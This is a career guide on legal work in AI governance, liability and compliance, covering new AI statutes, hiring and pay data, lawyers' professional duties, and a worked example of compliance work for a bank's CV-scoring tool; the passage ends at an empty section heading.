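# Legal careers in AI governance, liability and compliance

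## What kinds of legal work has AI created?

Lawyers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) do much the same things as lawyers in other industries: they advise companies, negotiate contracts, bring and defend lawsuits, and write and enforce rules. Laws written specifically for AI are unusually new. The European Union's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, and legislators have already rewritten parts of it. Governments and injured people have also begun to use much older laws against AI companies.

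Two kinds of company matter most here. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Deployers use AI systems that someone else built, as a bank does when it buys software to score loan applicants. Deployers far outnumber frontier developers, so much of the everyday legal work on AI is for deployers. But some lawyers enter the field because of catastrophic risk (the risk that AI causes mass deaths or damage on a national or global scale), which mostly concerns frontier developers.

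### How law reaches AI

Law reaches these companies through rules made in advance, through liability after harm, and through the state's powers over trade and security.

When a legislature makes rules in advance, the statute sets out who must do what, an agency often adds detail by regulation, and companies must obey whether or not anyone has been harmed. This creates compliance work, which means making an organisation follow the law and keeping records that prove it. Under Colorado's 2026 AI law, for example, developers and deployers must keep their compliance records for at least three years, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The state's attorney general must also issue rules by 1 January 2027 on what a deployer owes a person turned down by an automated decision. Someone in that office has to draft those rules,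 and counsel at each bank or employer in the state then has to work out what they require.

Liability comes in only after someone claims an injury, and a court then decides who pays. Contract, negligence, product liability and copyright supply most of the claims:

- In contract the parties have written their own rules, for instance on which of them pays if a model's output infringes somebody's copyright.
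- In negligence the person suing must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, failed to take it, and so caused the injury.
- Product liability makes a maker or seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product, sometimes under strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness. In US courts lawyers still argue over whether a chatbot is a product at all.
- Copyright owners sue over the copying of their works to train models. Developers answer with fair use, the US defence that permits some uses without the owner's consent.

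Nearly all of this law is older than modern AI. A litigator with ten years of cases about defective cars or pirated music already knows much of it.

Public authorities can sue too. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of being a "public nuisance", Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine against unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety.

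The state's powers over trade and security can work much faster than either. Export control law forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad, or to foreign persons, without a licence. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence, without the department having to write a general rule first. The letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026).

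In practice, compliance and litigation work overlap. Colorado's law gives individuals no new right to sue, but it determines how courts divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues for discrimination under existing law, so a compliance lawyer there is also preparing evidence for a later trial.

### The main laws in December 2026

Most of these laws are new or have changed since the start of the year. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it does not by itself bind private companies.

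| Law | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI in the EU | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Partly in effect; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | State attorney general | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
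| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with the same revenue line | Department of Financial Services and state attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | State attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; outside audits from 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that influence decisions on jobs, credit, housing and the like | State attorney general | Duties start on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays them |
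| Executive order of 11 December 2025 | Federal agencies | The president | Signed; tells agencies to challenge state AI laws |
| Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | The president | Signed; sets up voluntary security assessments |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers, in tiers by size | Commerce Department, US attorney general, and state ones that opt in | Pending in the House |
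| Senate draft of September 2026 | AI companies | Federal government | Under negotiation |

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system is one used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit. Extra duties on these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's overview. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems embedded in products until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European association. Any client alert from before the summer is out of date on this point. The National Law Review cautioned companies against reading the delay as a general pause, and new bans did take effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, as the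 Slovenian regulator AKOS explained. The amendment also widened the AI Office's part in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

California was the first American state to pass a law on frontier AI developers, SB 53. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) lists the law's main duties. One is to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The law took effect in January 2026, according to *California’s SB 53* (National Law Review, 2026). The text in *California Statutes* (Counsel Stack, 2026) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and allows only the attorney general to sue for it.

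New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It gives rulemaking power to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the department can also enforce the act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment copied California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. In July, Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins noted that the audits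 begin a year after the rest of the act takes effect.

Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower one shortly before the original was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. The change dropped both the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed the replacement in May, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new start date.

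Congress may yet displace much of this through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The December 2025 order already directed federal agencies to oppose state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A House draft of June 2026 proposed three years of preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its two sponsors, one from each party, then introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry lists the bill as with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senate negotiators want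 a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

For someone choosing a specialty, the scope of the preemption clause matters more than its existence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets and adds that generally applicable laws would survive, so negligence and consumer protection suits would probably continue much as before. If SB 53 were preempted, a lawyer who knew it well could still use most of that knowledge, because the federal bill also requires published frameworks and incident reports. The bill would also require annual independent audits, which SB 53 does not.

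### Who employs these lawyers

In-house counsel, who advise only the organisation that employs them, often handle AI alongside other work. At the security company Palo Alto Networks, the privacy team runs AI governance (the rules, roles and procedures for deciding which AI an organisation builds or uses and under what conditions). Dawn Maruna, a senior counsel there, described this on a panel that Vanderbilt Law School wrote up in *Navigating Different Paths to Legal Careers in AI and Technology Policy*.

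Law firms sell advice and courtroom work to many companies, and they advertise by explaining new laws for free. Five days after the EU published its amendment, Orrick's website had a list of eight changes to prioritise. Plaintiffs' firms act for people who say a company has injured them. They usually take a share of the winnings instead of an hourly fee, so they need cases with large damages and a defendant who can pay.

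Public agencies include attorneys general's offices, regulators and the staffs of legislative committees. Sean Perryman, another Vanderbilt panellist, left litigation to become counsel to a House committee, where he led the first congressional investigation into facial recognition. Nonprofits do research, advocacy or both. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, publishes section-by-section commentary on a federal AI bill. Universities pay law professors and fellows to teach and write, and a few, including Vanderbilt, have set up AI law labs.

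### Whom a lawyer serves

The duties that come with acting for a client distinguish a practising lawyer's work from research and advocacy. In the United States, each state sets its own rules of professional conduct, and most follow the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*.

Loyalty means that a lawyer pursues the client's lawful aims even when the lawyer would prefer others. A lawyer can argue with the client, and can often resign, but cannot stay and quietly work against the client's interests. An in-house lawyer's client is the company, not its chief executive or staff, so an engineer who raises a safety concern with the legal department may need their own lawyer. Government lawyers also serve their agency or the state, regardless of their private views on AI risk.

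Lawyers must keep confidential nearly everything they learn through their work, even after they leave the job, with narrow exceptions. The *Model Rules* permit a lawyer to reveal what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. This exception is narrower in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because the lawyer must reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent a criminal act likely to cause such harm. Disclosing a dangerous but lawful decision to release a model would not obviously qualify.

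The rules on conflicts stop a lawyer from acting against a current client, even in an unrelated matter, unless the affected clients give informed written consent. They also stop a lawyer from switching sides in the same or a closely related matter without the former client's consent. A client of one lawyer in a firm generally counts as a client of all its lawyers. A firm that handles an AI developer's office leases will therefore usually have to turn away a family that wants to sue the developer over a chatbot. This helps to explain why plaintiffs' firms and corporate firms are mostly separate businesses.

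A professor or nonprofit researcher who has no client is free of most of these constraints, and can criticise any company or publicly change their mind. But they lack access to a developer's internal test results, which the developer's own counsel may read but may not repeat. Former counsel who join an advocacy group must still keep confidential what they learned while representing their old client. Policy jobs inside companies fall between independent research and acting as a company's counsel. Perryman, for example, now heads AI and fairness policy at Uber. A lawyer in such a job owes the company a lawyer's duties only when acting as its lawyer, but an employee's ordinary duties and any confidentiality agreement apply either way.

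### The law of AI and AI for law

All of this work concerns what the law requires of people who build and use AI. Another busy field involves selling AI tools to lawyers or using them for legal tasks such as drafting, reviewing contracts, and searching documents in discovery (the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence). Software companies hire lawyers to design, test and sell these tools, and law firms hire lawyers to choose the tools and train colleagues, all of which they can do well without knowing the EU AI Act.

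Legal work about AI sometimes overlaps with legal work done using AI. A law firm that feeds client documents into a vendor's model is itself a deployer, and the lawyer who writes its policy on which tools are safe for confidential material is doing AI governance. But job advertisements often conflate the two. "AI counsel" can mean someone who negotiates a developer's contracts or someone who rolls out drafting software. A count of legal vacancies that mention AI will include both, along with jobs where applicants are only expected to use a chatbot.

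Figures for AI jobs in general are even less helpful. The California Governor's Office cites a finding that 15.7% of US job postings for AI in 2024 were in California, compared with 8.8% in Texas. This gives a lawyer some idea of where AI employers are recruiting, but not of how many want a lawyer. For a single vacancy, the list of duties is a better guide than the title to whether the work is in the law of AI. A post that involves statutes, regulators, contracts over AI systems or claims about harm is, while one that involves legal software and its users generally is not.

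## Which legal specialties are in demand, and what do they pay?

Standard measures of legal hiring do not separate AI work from other work, so the evidence on demand comes from job moves, surveys and rankings. That evidence is strongest for lawyers who add AI to an established specialty, such as privacy, litigation or the financing of data centres. There is very little evidence of hiring for work on catastrophic risk.

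### Moves from large firms to AI companies

The most precise count of lawyers leaving large US firms for AI companies comes from Firm Prospects, which tracks lawyers' job changes through public sources. In the first half of 2026, it recorded 15,988 moves into and out of the Am Law 200, the 200 US law firms with the highest revenue. Only 46 of these were lawyers leaving for AI companies, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Comes Calling As BigLaw Associates Trade the Billable Hour* (2026). Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, hired 22 of them, its competitor Legora five, Anthropic eight and OpenAI five. Forty of the 46 were associates, the salaried lawyers below partner.

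The 46 make up 0.29% of the recorded moves. That share looks a little low because the total includes 8,804 moves from one firm to another. Among the other 7,184 moves, which include people joining the firms from outside, the share is still only 0.6%.

The 13 lawyers Anthropic and OpenAI hired from the largest US firms in six months are the most relevant to safety, but the two companies did not necessarily hire them as counsel. Fifteen of the 46 became "legal engineers", and LawFuel reports that the rest went into research, strategy and "go-to-market" (sales and marketing) roles. Law360's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal* also describes the work as often outside the legal field. So probably only a few of the 13 took jobs that touch on safety.

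The count leaves out lawyers who join a developer from a technology company, a government agency or a small firm, as well as all hiring by regulators and advocacy groups. A developer that wants an experienced product counsel might well look first at other technology companies. So although few lawyers move directly from a large firm to a frontier developer, developers may still be hiring plenty of lawyers from elsewhere.

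Legal engineers turn lawyers' ways of working into software. Krajelis (2026), in *The rise of the legal engineer*, interviewed Jana Elmore, a litigation associate with ten years' experience and no technical background who became a legal engineer at Legora. Elmore describes legal engineers as translators between the technology and the profession. David Wang, chief innovation officer at Cooley, told Krajelis that the title has no fixed definition, and law firms often prefer titles with "innovation" in them. Lacie Marshall, co-founder of Onward Legal Innovation, sees law firms and software companies competing for the same few people. The job suits lawyers who like building tools, but it offers little influence over how AI is regulated or made safe.

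### Hiring inside law firms

Law firms' hiring of AI specialists seems to be growing quickly. SurePoint, a legal technology company, found that lateral hiring of associates in AI (hiring from other employers, not straight from law school) grew by 106% in 2025, according to Global Legal Post's *Demand for AI experience drives lateral associate hiring increase, study finds*. The number of hires is unknown, so this could be a rise from 16 to 33 or from 500 to 1,030. Global Legal Post attributes the hiring partly to clients' questions about copyright, privacy and liability, and partly to the firms' own modernisation, so the category probably includes both the law of AI and the use of AI in legal work.

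SurePoint's *Legal Hiring Remained Resilient Throughout Q2* (2026) reports 1,982 new openings at Am Law 200 firms in the second quarter of 2026, 31.3% more than a year earlier, but this covers every practice area. Overall demand for law firms' work rose by 2.7% in the first quarter, roughly triple the long-run average, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026). Some of the growth in AI practices may simply reflect a busy legal market.

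Data-centre work is the clearest case of a legal specialty growing because of AI. *Kirkland leads for data centre recruitment as lateral hiring at US firms* (Peacock, 2026) reported in October that lateral moves involving data-centre expertise were on course to more than triple from their 2020 level. These lawyers deal with land, power supply, construction contracts and loans. An experienced energy or real estate lawyer can do this work without knowing any AI statute, and it has little to do with AI governance.

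### What the Forbes list measures

Forbes' first list of America's top AI lawyers has 50 names. Of these, 22 do advisory work, 19 litigation and four intellectual property litigation, according to LawFuel's November 2026 analysis, *Forbes’ Top AI Lawyers*. The other five work in technology transactions, project finance and appeals.

Forbes's list of AI lawyers doesn't show where the jobs are. Forbes chose people for their reputation, influence, practice impact and thought leadership, according to a Linklaters announcement in LawFuel's *Linklaters’ AI Lawyer Named by Forbes in AI Law List* (2026). For its general list of top lawyers, Forbes gathers nominations and scores candidates on weighted criteria, according to Morrison Foerster's *Forbes Names Four MoFo Lawyers to America’s Top Lawyers List* (2026). Such criteria favour partners with famous clients. Compliance lawyers inside banks have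 almost no chance of appearing, even if banks are hiring hundreds of them. The list also has a fixed number of places, so it would look much the same whether demand doubled or halved.

LawFuel's article offers better evidence of demand when it reports that about 150 federal lawsuits challenge the use of online material to train AI models. Andy Gass, a partner at Latham & Watkins, estimates that the firm does defence work in nearly half of them. That many lawsuits means a lot of work for lawyers on both sides, but Latham's share suggests that the defence jobs are concentrated in a few firms.

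### How many companies are hiring for AI governance?

Writing about AI governance careers often repeats that 77% of organisations are working on AI governance and that only 1.5% have enough staff for it. Both figures come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which IAPP published with Credo AI. IAPP is a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, and Credo AI sells AI governance software. The answers are from spring 2024, when just over 670 people in 45 countries and territories filled in IAPP's annual governance survey.

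In IAPP's survey, 77% of respondents said their organisation was currently working on AI governance, which could mean a department of 20 people or one privacy lawyer drafting a policy. When asked how many additional staff their organisation would need in the next 12 months, 1.5% (10 of 671) said none, and most (78%) chose the range of one to ten people. These answers are forecasts of need, mostly from people with a professional interest in the field, not counts of open jobs. Elsewhere the report describes them as the number of people whom organisations expected to "task" with AI governance, which could include existing employees who take on extra duties.

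In the same survey, only 8% of respondents said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional, or 10% of those already working on AI governance. The share rose with the AI governance budget, from 6% for budgets below $100,000 to 38% for those above $5 million. Since 64% of respondents thought their budget too small, employers probably had no plans to pay for many of the staff respondents wanted.

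Lawyers are most likely to enter this work through privacy or general compliance. Privacy teams had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance teams in another 22%, according to the summary of the report by Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025). But privacy teams are shrinking. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Half of the respondents expected their privacy budget to fall in the next 12 months, even though 37% said that legal and compliance roles on their teams were understaffed.

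IAPP ran a newer governance survey of over 600 respondents between April and June 2025, but the resulting *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) left team sizes and recruiting to later publications. IAPP does not seem to have published a 2026 edition of its profession report, whose staffing figures come from a 2024 survey and predate both the AI Act's entry into force and all the American frontier AI laws. Those laws may well have increased hiring since the survey.

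### Is AI reducing junior hiring?

Firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 new graduates in 2025, 538 (7.5%) fewer than in 2024, according to data from NALP, the US association for legal recruitment, reported in LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026). In September 2026, Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology positions at its new AI subsidiary, and Covington & Burling, Cravath, Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins were also looking for technology and AI staff.

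LawFuel infers that AI is behind both trends. This is plausible, because AI tools now do much of the research and drafting that firms used to give to first-year associates. But the 2025 figures are a poor test of it. Large firms choose most of their first-years through summer programmes, which they usually fill about two years before the students graduate. They therefore made most of their decisions about the class of 2025 in 2023, when few firms had much experience with AI tools. Use has spread a lot since then. SurePoint's *2025 State of the Legal Industry Report* (2026) found that a majority of lawyers used generative AI in their work and that 63% of mid-sized firms had formally adopted it. Hiring figures for the classes of 2027 and 2028 will therefore be a better test of LawFuel's inference.

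Firms' plans are more worrying for students than last year's numbers. Global Legal Post reported that 86% of large firms in a survey by the bank Citi planned to have more associates by the end of 2027, but only 35% planned to take on more first-years. Lateral hires already made up 51% of new associates at Am Law 200 firms in 2025, and Firm Prospects (2026) found that these firms favoured senior lawyers that year. Associates in general are still in demand. SurePoint counted 26% more open positions for them in June 2026 than a year earlier.

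The hard part is getting a first job. A lawyer with three or four years in privacy or litigation is well placed to move into AI work, but a student who plans to get that experience at a large firm should have a backup plan.

### Pay

The largest pay survey for AI governance is IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025). More than 1,600 people in over 60 countries, not all of them lawyers, answered it in March and April 2025.

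| Group | Median salary |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Both privacy and AI governance | $169,700 |
| Legal and compliance roles in the technology sector | $205,000 |
| Technical AI governance roles in the technology sector | $221,000 |

The infographic for IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025) puts the average base salary of AI governance legal and compliance professionals at $190,000. This excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay at a frontier developer.

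A privacy lawyer who takes on AI governance may not earn $46,700 more. Some of that gap probably reflects seniority and location, since the median across the whole survey was $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe. The same caution applies to IAPP's finding that people with its AI governance certificate earn 26% more than people with no certificate. IAPP sells the certificate, and Kanthasamy and Jones warn that their results on certification do not necessarily prove cause and effect.

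Recruiters' surveys offer some evidence that combined roles pay more. JW Michaels' *Privacy Comp Survey 2025* (2025) found that privacy lawyers' pay was still rising, and that roles covering privacy, AI and data ethics in several jurisdictions paid more. But a quarter of the candidates in Barclay Simpson's *2026 Data Privacy and AI Governance Salary and bonus trends* (2026) named low advertised pay as their biggest obstacle to finding a new role.

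Large law firms pay associates more than most of these jobs pay. The biggest US firms tend to match one another's salaries, and the scale Cravath adopted in November 2023 ran from $225,000 for a first-year associate to $435,000 for an eighth-year, before bonuses. Even the first-year figure is above the median for legal and compliance staff in the technology sector.

Government pays experienced lawyers much less. In 2025 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal civil servants, had a maximum salary of $195,200, though some financial regulators have their own, higher scales. An eighth-year associate who moved to an ordinary federal agency could therefore lose more than half their salary.

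Nonprofits also usually pay less than large firms, but their pay varies too much for an average to help an applicant. US charities generally have to report what their best-paid employees earn on Form 990, a public tax return, so applicants can often check what a particular organisation pays its senior staff. Fellowships pay a stipend rather than a salary.

### Specialties ranked by evidence of demand

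This ranking reflects how well the evidence supports demand for each specialty, and not how much the work reduces risk.

1. **Data-centre transactions.** The evidence is a count of actual moves between employers, tracked since 2020.
2. **Privacy combined with AI governance.** Surveys by IAPP and by recruiters agree that combined roles pay more. The direct evidence on vacancies is weaker, and dates from 2024.
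3. **Litigation over AI.** Court filings are hard evidence of work, and state attorneys general have begun to add to them. How many new lawyers this work needs is much less clear.
4. **AI advice in law firms.** SurePoint's 106% would put this higher if it came with a number of hires.
5. **Legal engineering.** Employers describe strong demand, but Firm Prospects found only 15 such moves from the largest firms in six months.
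6. **Legal work at frontier developers.** Thirteen lawyers moved from the largest firms to Anthropic and OpenAI, and some or all of them took other kinds of work.
7. **Enforcement, export control, whistleblower representation and safety advocacy.** None of these surveys or databases counts such jobs. New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's new law both give state officials more to do from January 2027, but a legislature can create a duty without funding a post. A lawyer interested in this work has to ask each office or organisation whether it has money to hire.

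## What does an AI governance or compliance lawyer inside a company do?

At an ordinary company, such as a bank, an insurer or a retailer, the AI governance lawyer deals with systems the company has bought or adapted. The lawyer identifies those systems, works out which laws apply to each, and gets colleagues to follow those laws and keep proof that they did. Much of this work happens outside the legal department, because human resources, procurement and IT staff choose and run the tools.

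Suppose a bank with offices in Frankfurt and Denver buys a tool that scores every job applicant based on their CV. The bank is the deployer. The vendor is the "provider" under EU law and the "developer" under Colorado law. The lawyer's work on the tool has seven steps.

| Step | Document | EU duty and start date | Colorado duty from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Register of AI systems | None stated | None stated |
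| Classification | Memo on each system's legal status | High-risk rules, 2 December 2027 | Rules for tools that "materially influence" a decision |
| Impact assessment | Data protection impact assessment | Already in force | None |
| Vendor contract | Contract with the vendor's documentation attached | Use the tool as instructed, 2 December 2027 | Developer must supply documentation |
| Oversight and notices | Oversight procedure; notices to applicants | Trained overseers and notice, 2 December 2027 | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days of a rejection; human review on request |
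| Records | Retention schedule | Logs for at least six months, 2 December 2027 | Records for at least three years |
| Incidents | Incident plan and reports | Report and suspend use, 2 December 2027 | No duty to report; usually 60 days to fix a violation |

As of early December 2026, Colorado's deadline is less than four weeks away, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The attorney general's office did not hold its hearing on the detailed rules until 26 October, so companies have had to prepare from a draft. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the EU's delay covers deployers as well as providers because it applies to all of chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the change to delays with technical standards and national authorities.

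### Finding and classifying the systems

Neither law expressly requires a register of AI systems, but the lawyer needs one for the later steps. Invoices will show which tools the bank has bought, but the lawyer also has to interview teams or send out a questionnaire to learn, for example, that a recruiter in Denver pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts such a chatbot only if nobody intends it for decisions on matters such as jobs and credit, and an acceptable use policy forbids that use.

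In the EU, the lawyer first checks each system against the AI Act's list of banned practices. Since February 2025 the Act has banned most tools that infer people's emotions at work, and the European Commission's guidelines extend this to recruitment. The bank therefore can't use a video-interview tool that reads applicants' faces for enthusiasm. A CV-scoring tool is legal but high-risk. Tools that do only a narrow procedural task can avoid the high-risk label unless they profile people, as this one does by scoring applicants.

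Colorado's law covers the bank's tool if the tool's score is more than a trivial factor in a hiring decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking applicants, but not if the tool only summarises CVs for a recruiter. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the state's October draft would presume that a score influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker reviewed the score and the decision was consistent with it. The Chamber objects that the presumption would apply even to a recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently. But the draft lets the bank rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, so a careful lawyer would have recruiters write down their reasons as they decide.

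The two laws also treat existing tools differently. Colorado's law applies to every decision made from 1 January 2027, however old the tool. In the EU, Orrick notes, a system put on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A bank that bought its tool in 2026 might therefore never have to meet the new deployer duties. But vendors often update AI products, so the register needs version numbers and dates, and the lawyer has to judge which updates are substantial.

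A bank that adapts AI can take on a vendor's duties as well. If its engineers set up a general-purpose model to score CVs, the EU AI Act treats the bank as the provider of a high-risk system. The bank must then write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. Colorado exempts companies from a developer's duties if they build a tool only for internal use, but the bank would still be a deployer.

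### Assessing the impact

The AI Act introduced a fundamental rights impact assessment, but many users of high-risk systems don't have to do one. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the rule, which applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Our bank must therefore do one for the model that scores its loan applicants, but not for its hiring tool.

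The hiring tool needs a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. That duty has applied since 2018, and the AI Act's delay doesn't affect it. The lawyer, usually with the privacy team, describes what the tool does with applicants' data, why the bank needs it, what risks it poses to applicants and how the bank will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the bank must consult the privacy authority before using the tool.

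Colorado's new law requires no impact assessment, but discrimination law still applies, and using an automated tool is no defence. The bank therefore has good reason to test whether the tool rejects some groups more often than others. In the EU, such a test may need data on ethnicity or disability, which the GDPR normally bars companies from using. The July 2026 amendment lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick notes that the amendment doesn't oblige them to run the test. Testing also creates a legal risk, because a bad result that the bank ignored would be damaging evidence in a discrimination suit.

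### Negotiating with the vendor

The bank's lawyer can demand the documents that Colorado's law requires the tool's developer to provide. The developer must state the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also tell deployers about updates that are likely to affect the tool's output. The bank needs this information for its own compliance, because it can't explain a rejection without knowing what went into the score.

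Liability is harder to negotiate. Buyers of software often ask for an indemnity, a promise that the vendor will cover their losses if someone sues. From 1 January 2027, Colorado law will void an indemnity to the extent that it covers a company's liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination through such a tool. When courts divide fault between the bank and the vendor, the vendor will be liable only if the bank used the tool in a way the vendor intended, marketed, configured or agreed to.

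The contract's description of the intended use may therefore matter more than the indemnity. If the description covers only applicants for branch jobs and the bank also scores software engineers, the bank may bear the whole loss on the engineers' claims. The vendor can still obtain an indemnity against uses it never intended if it supplied the required documents. Both sides can also buy insurance.

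For Frankfurt, the lawyer should also get access to the tool's logs, the records it generates automatically. The AI Act requires deployers to keep only the logs they control, and many hiring tools run on the vendor's servers. Without a right to the logs, the bank would struggle to investigate a complaint.

### Human oversight and notices

Once the high-risk duties start, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. IAPP advises companies to prove this with a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers a check, an escalation route and a record of what happened. Companies tend to point to an organisational chart instead. For the hiring tool, the proof could be a one-page procedure that lets a named recruiter overrule any score and requires a check if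 rejections suddenly rise. The general duty to train staff became lighter in July 2026. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", whereas the original Act required them to ensure it.

In Colorado, each rejected applicant can ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider primary evidence such as the CV, and must not default to the score. Crenshaw tells the state that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override, which leaves out the last two conditions. If the bank rejects 3,000 people for 40 jobs, the lawyer has to decide how many reviews are commercially reasonable, and the statute doesn't define the phrase.

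The bank must tell applicants in both places that it uses the tool. In Frankfurt, it must also inform workers' representatives and affected staff before it uses the tool on employees, for example to choose whom to promote. In Denver, a prominent notice on the careers page is enough at first, but within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the bank must send them a plain-language account of the decision and the tool's part in it, with instructions for getting more information and exercising their rights.

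These letters will be new to many employers, because the Colorado Privacy Act expressly excludes employees and job applicants, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out. The October draft goes further than the statute's wording and would require deployers to name each source of personal data and disclose an applicant's final score on request. The Chamber wants both requirements narrowed, partly to protect vendors' scoring methods.

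A company that also recruits in California needs a separate analysis. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If a recruiter understands the score, weighs it with other information and can change the decision, the tool falls outside California's rules but can still fall under Colorado's.

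### Records and incidents

The bank must keep records of its Colorado hiring decisions for at least three years after each decision. The EU minimum for logs is six months, though financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. The lawyer can't apply the longest period to everyone, because the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The retention schedule therefore needs separate entries for Frankfurt and Denver.

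Suppose that in March 2028 a recruiter notices that the tool gives almost everyone with a career break a very low score. If the high-risk rules apply to the tool, the lawyer has to decide whether this is a risk to applicants' fundamental rights. If it is, the bank must stop using the tool and tell the vendor and the national authority without undue delay. The bank must report a "serious incident" immediately, starting with the vendor. The Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination could qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

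Colorado has no equivalent reporting duty. If the attorney general finds a violation that the bank can fix, the bank normally gets 60 days to fix it before the state sues. That grace period doesn't protect a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires in 2030. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. If a court counted each missing rejection letter separately, 500 of them could cost the bank up to $10 million. The bank could also lose the 60 days if an internal email showed that it knew about the missing letters and did nothing.

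### Where the job sits in the organisation

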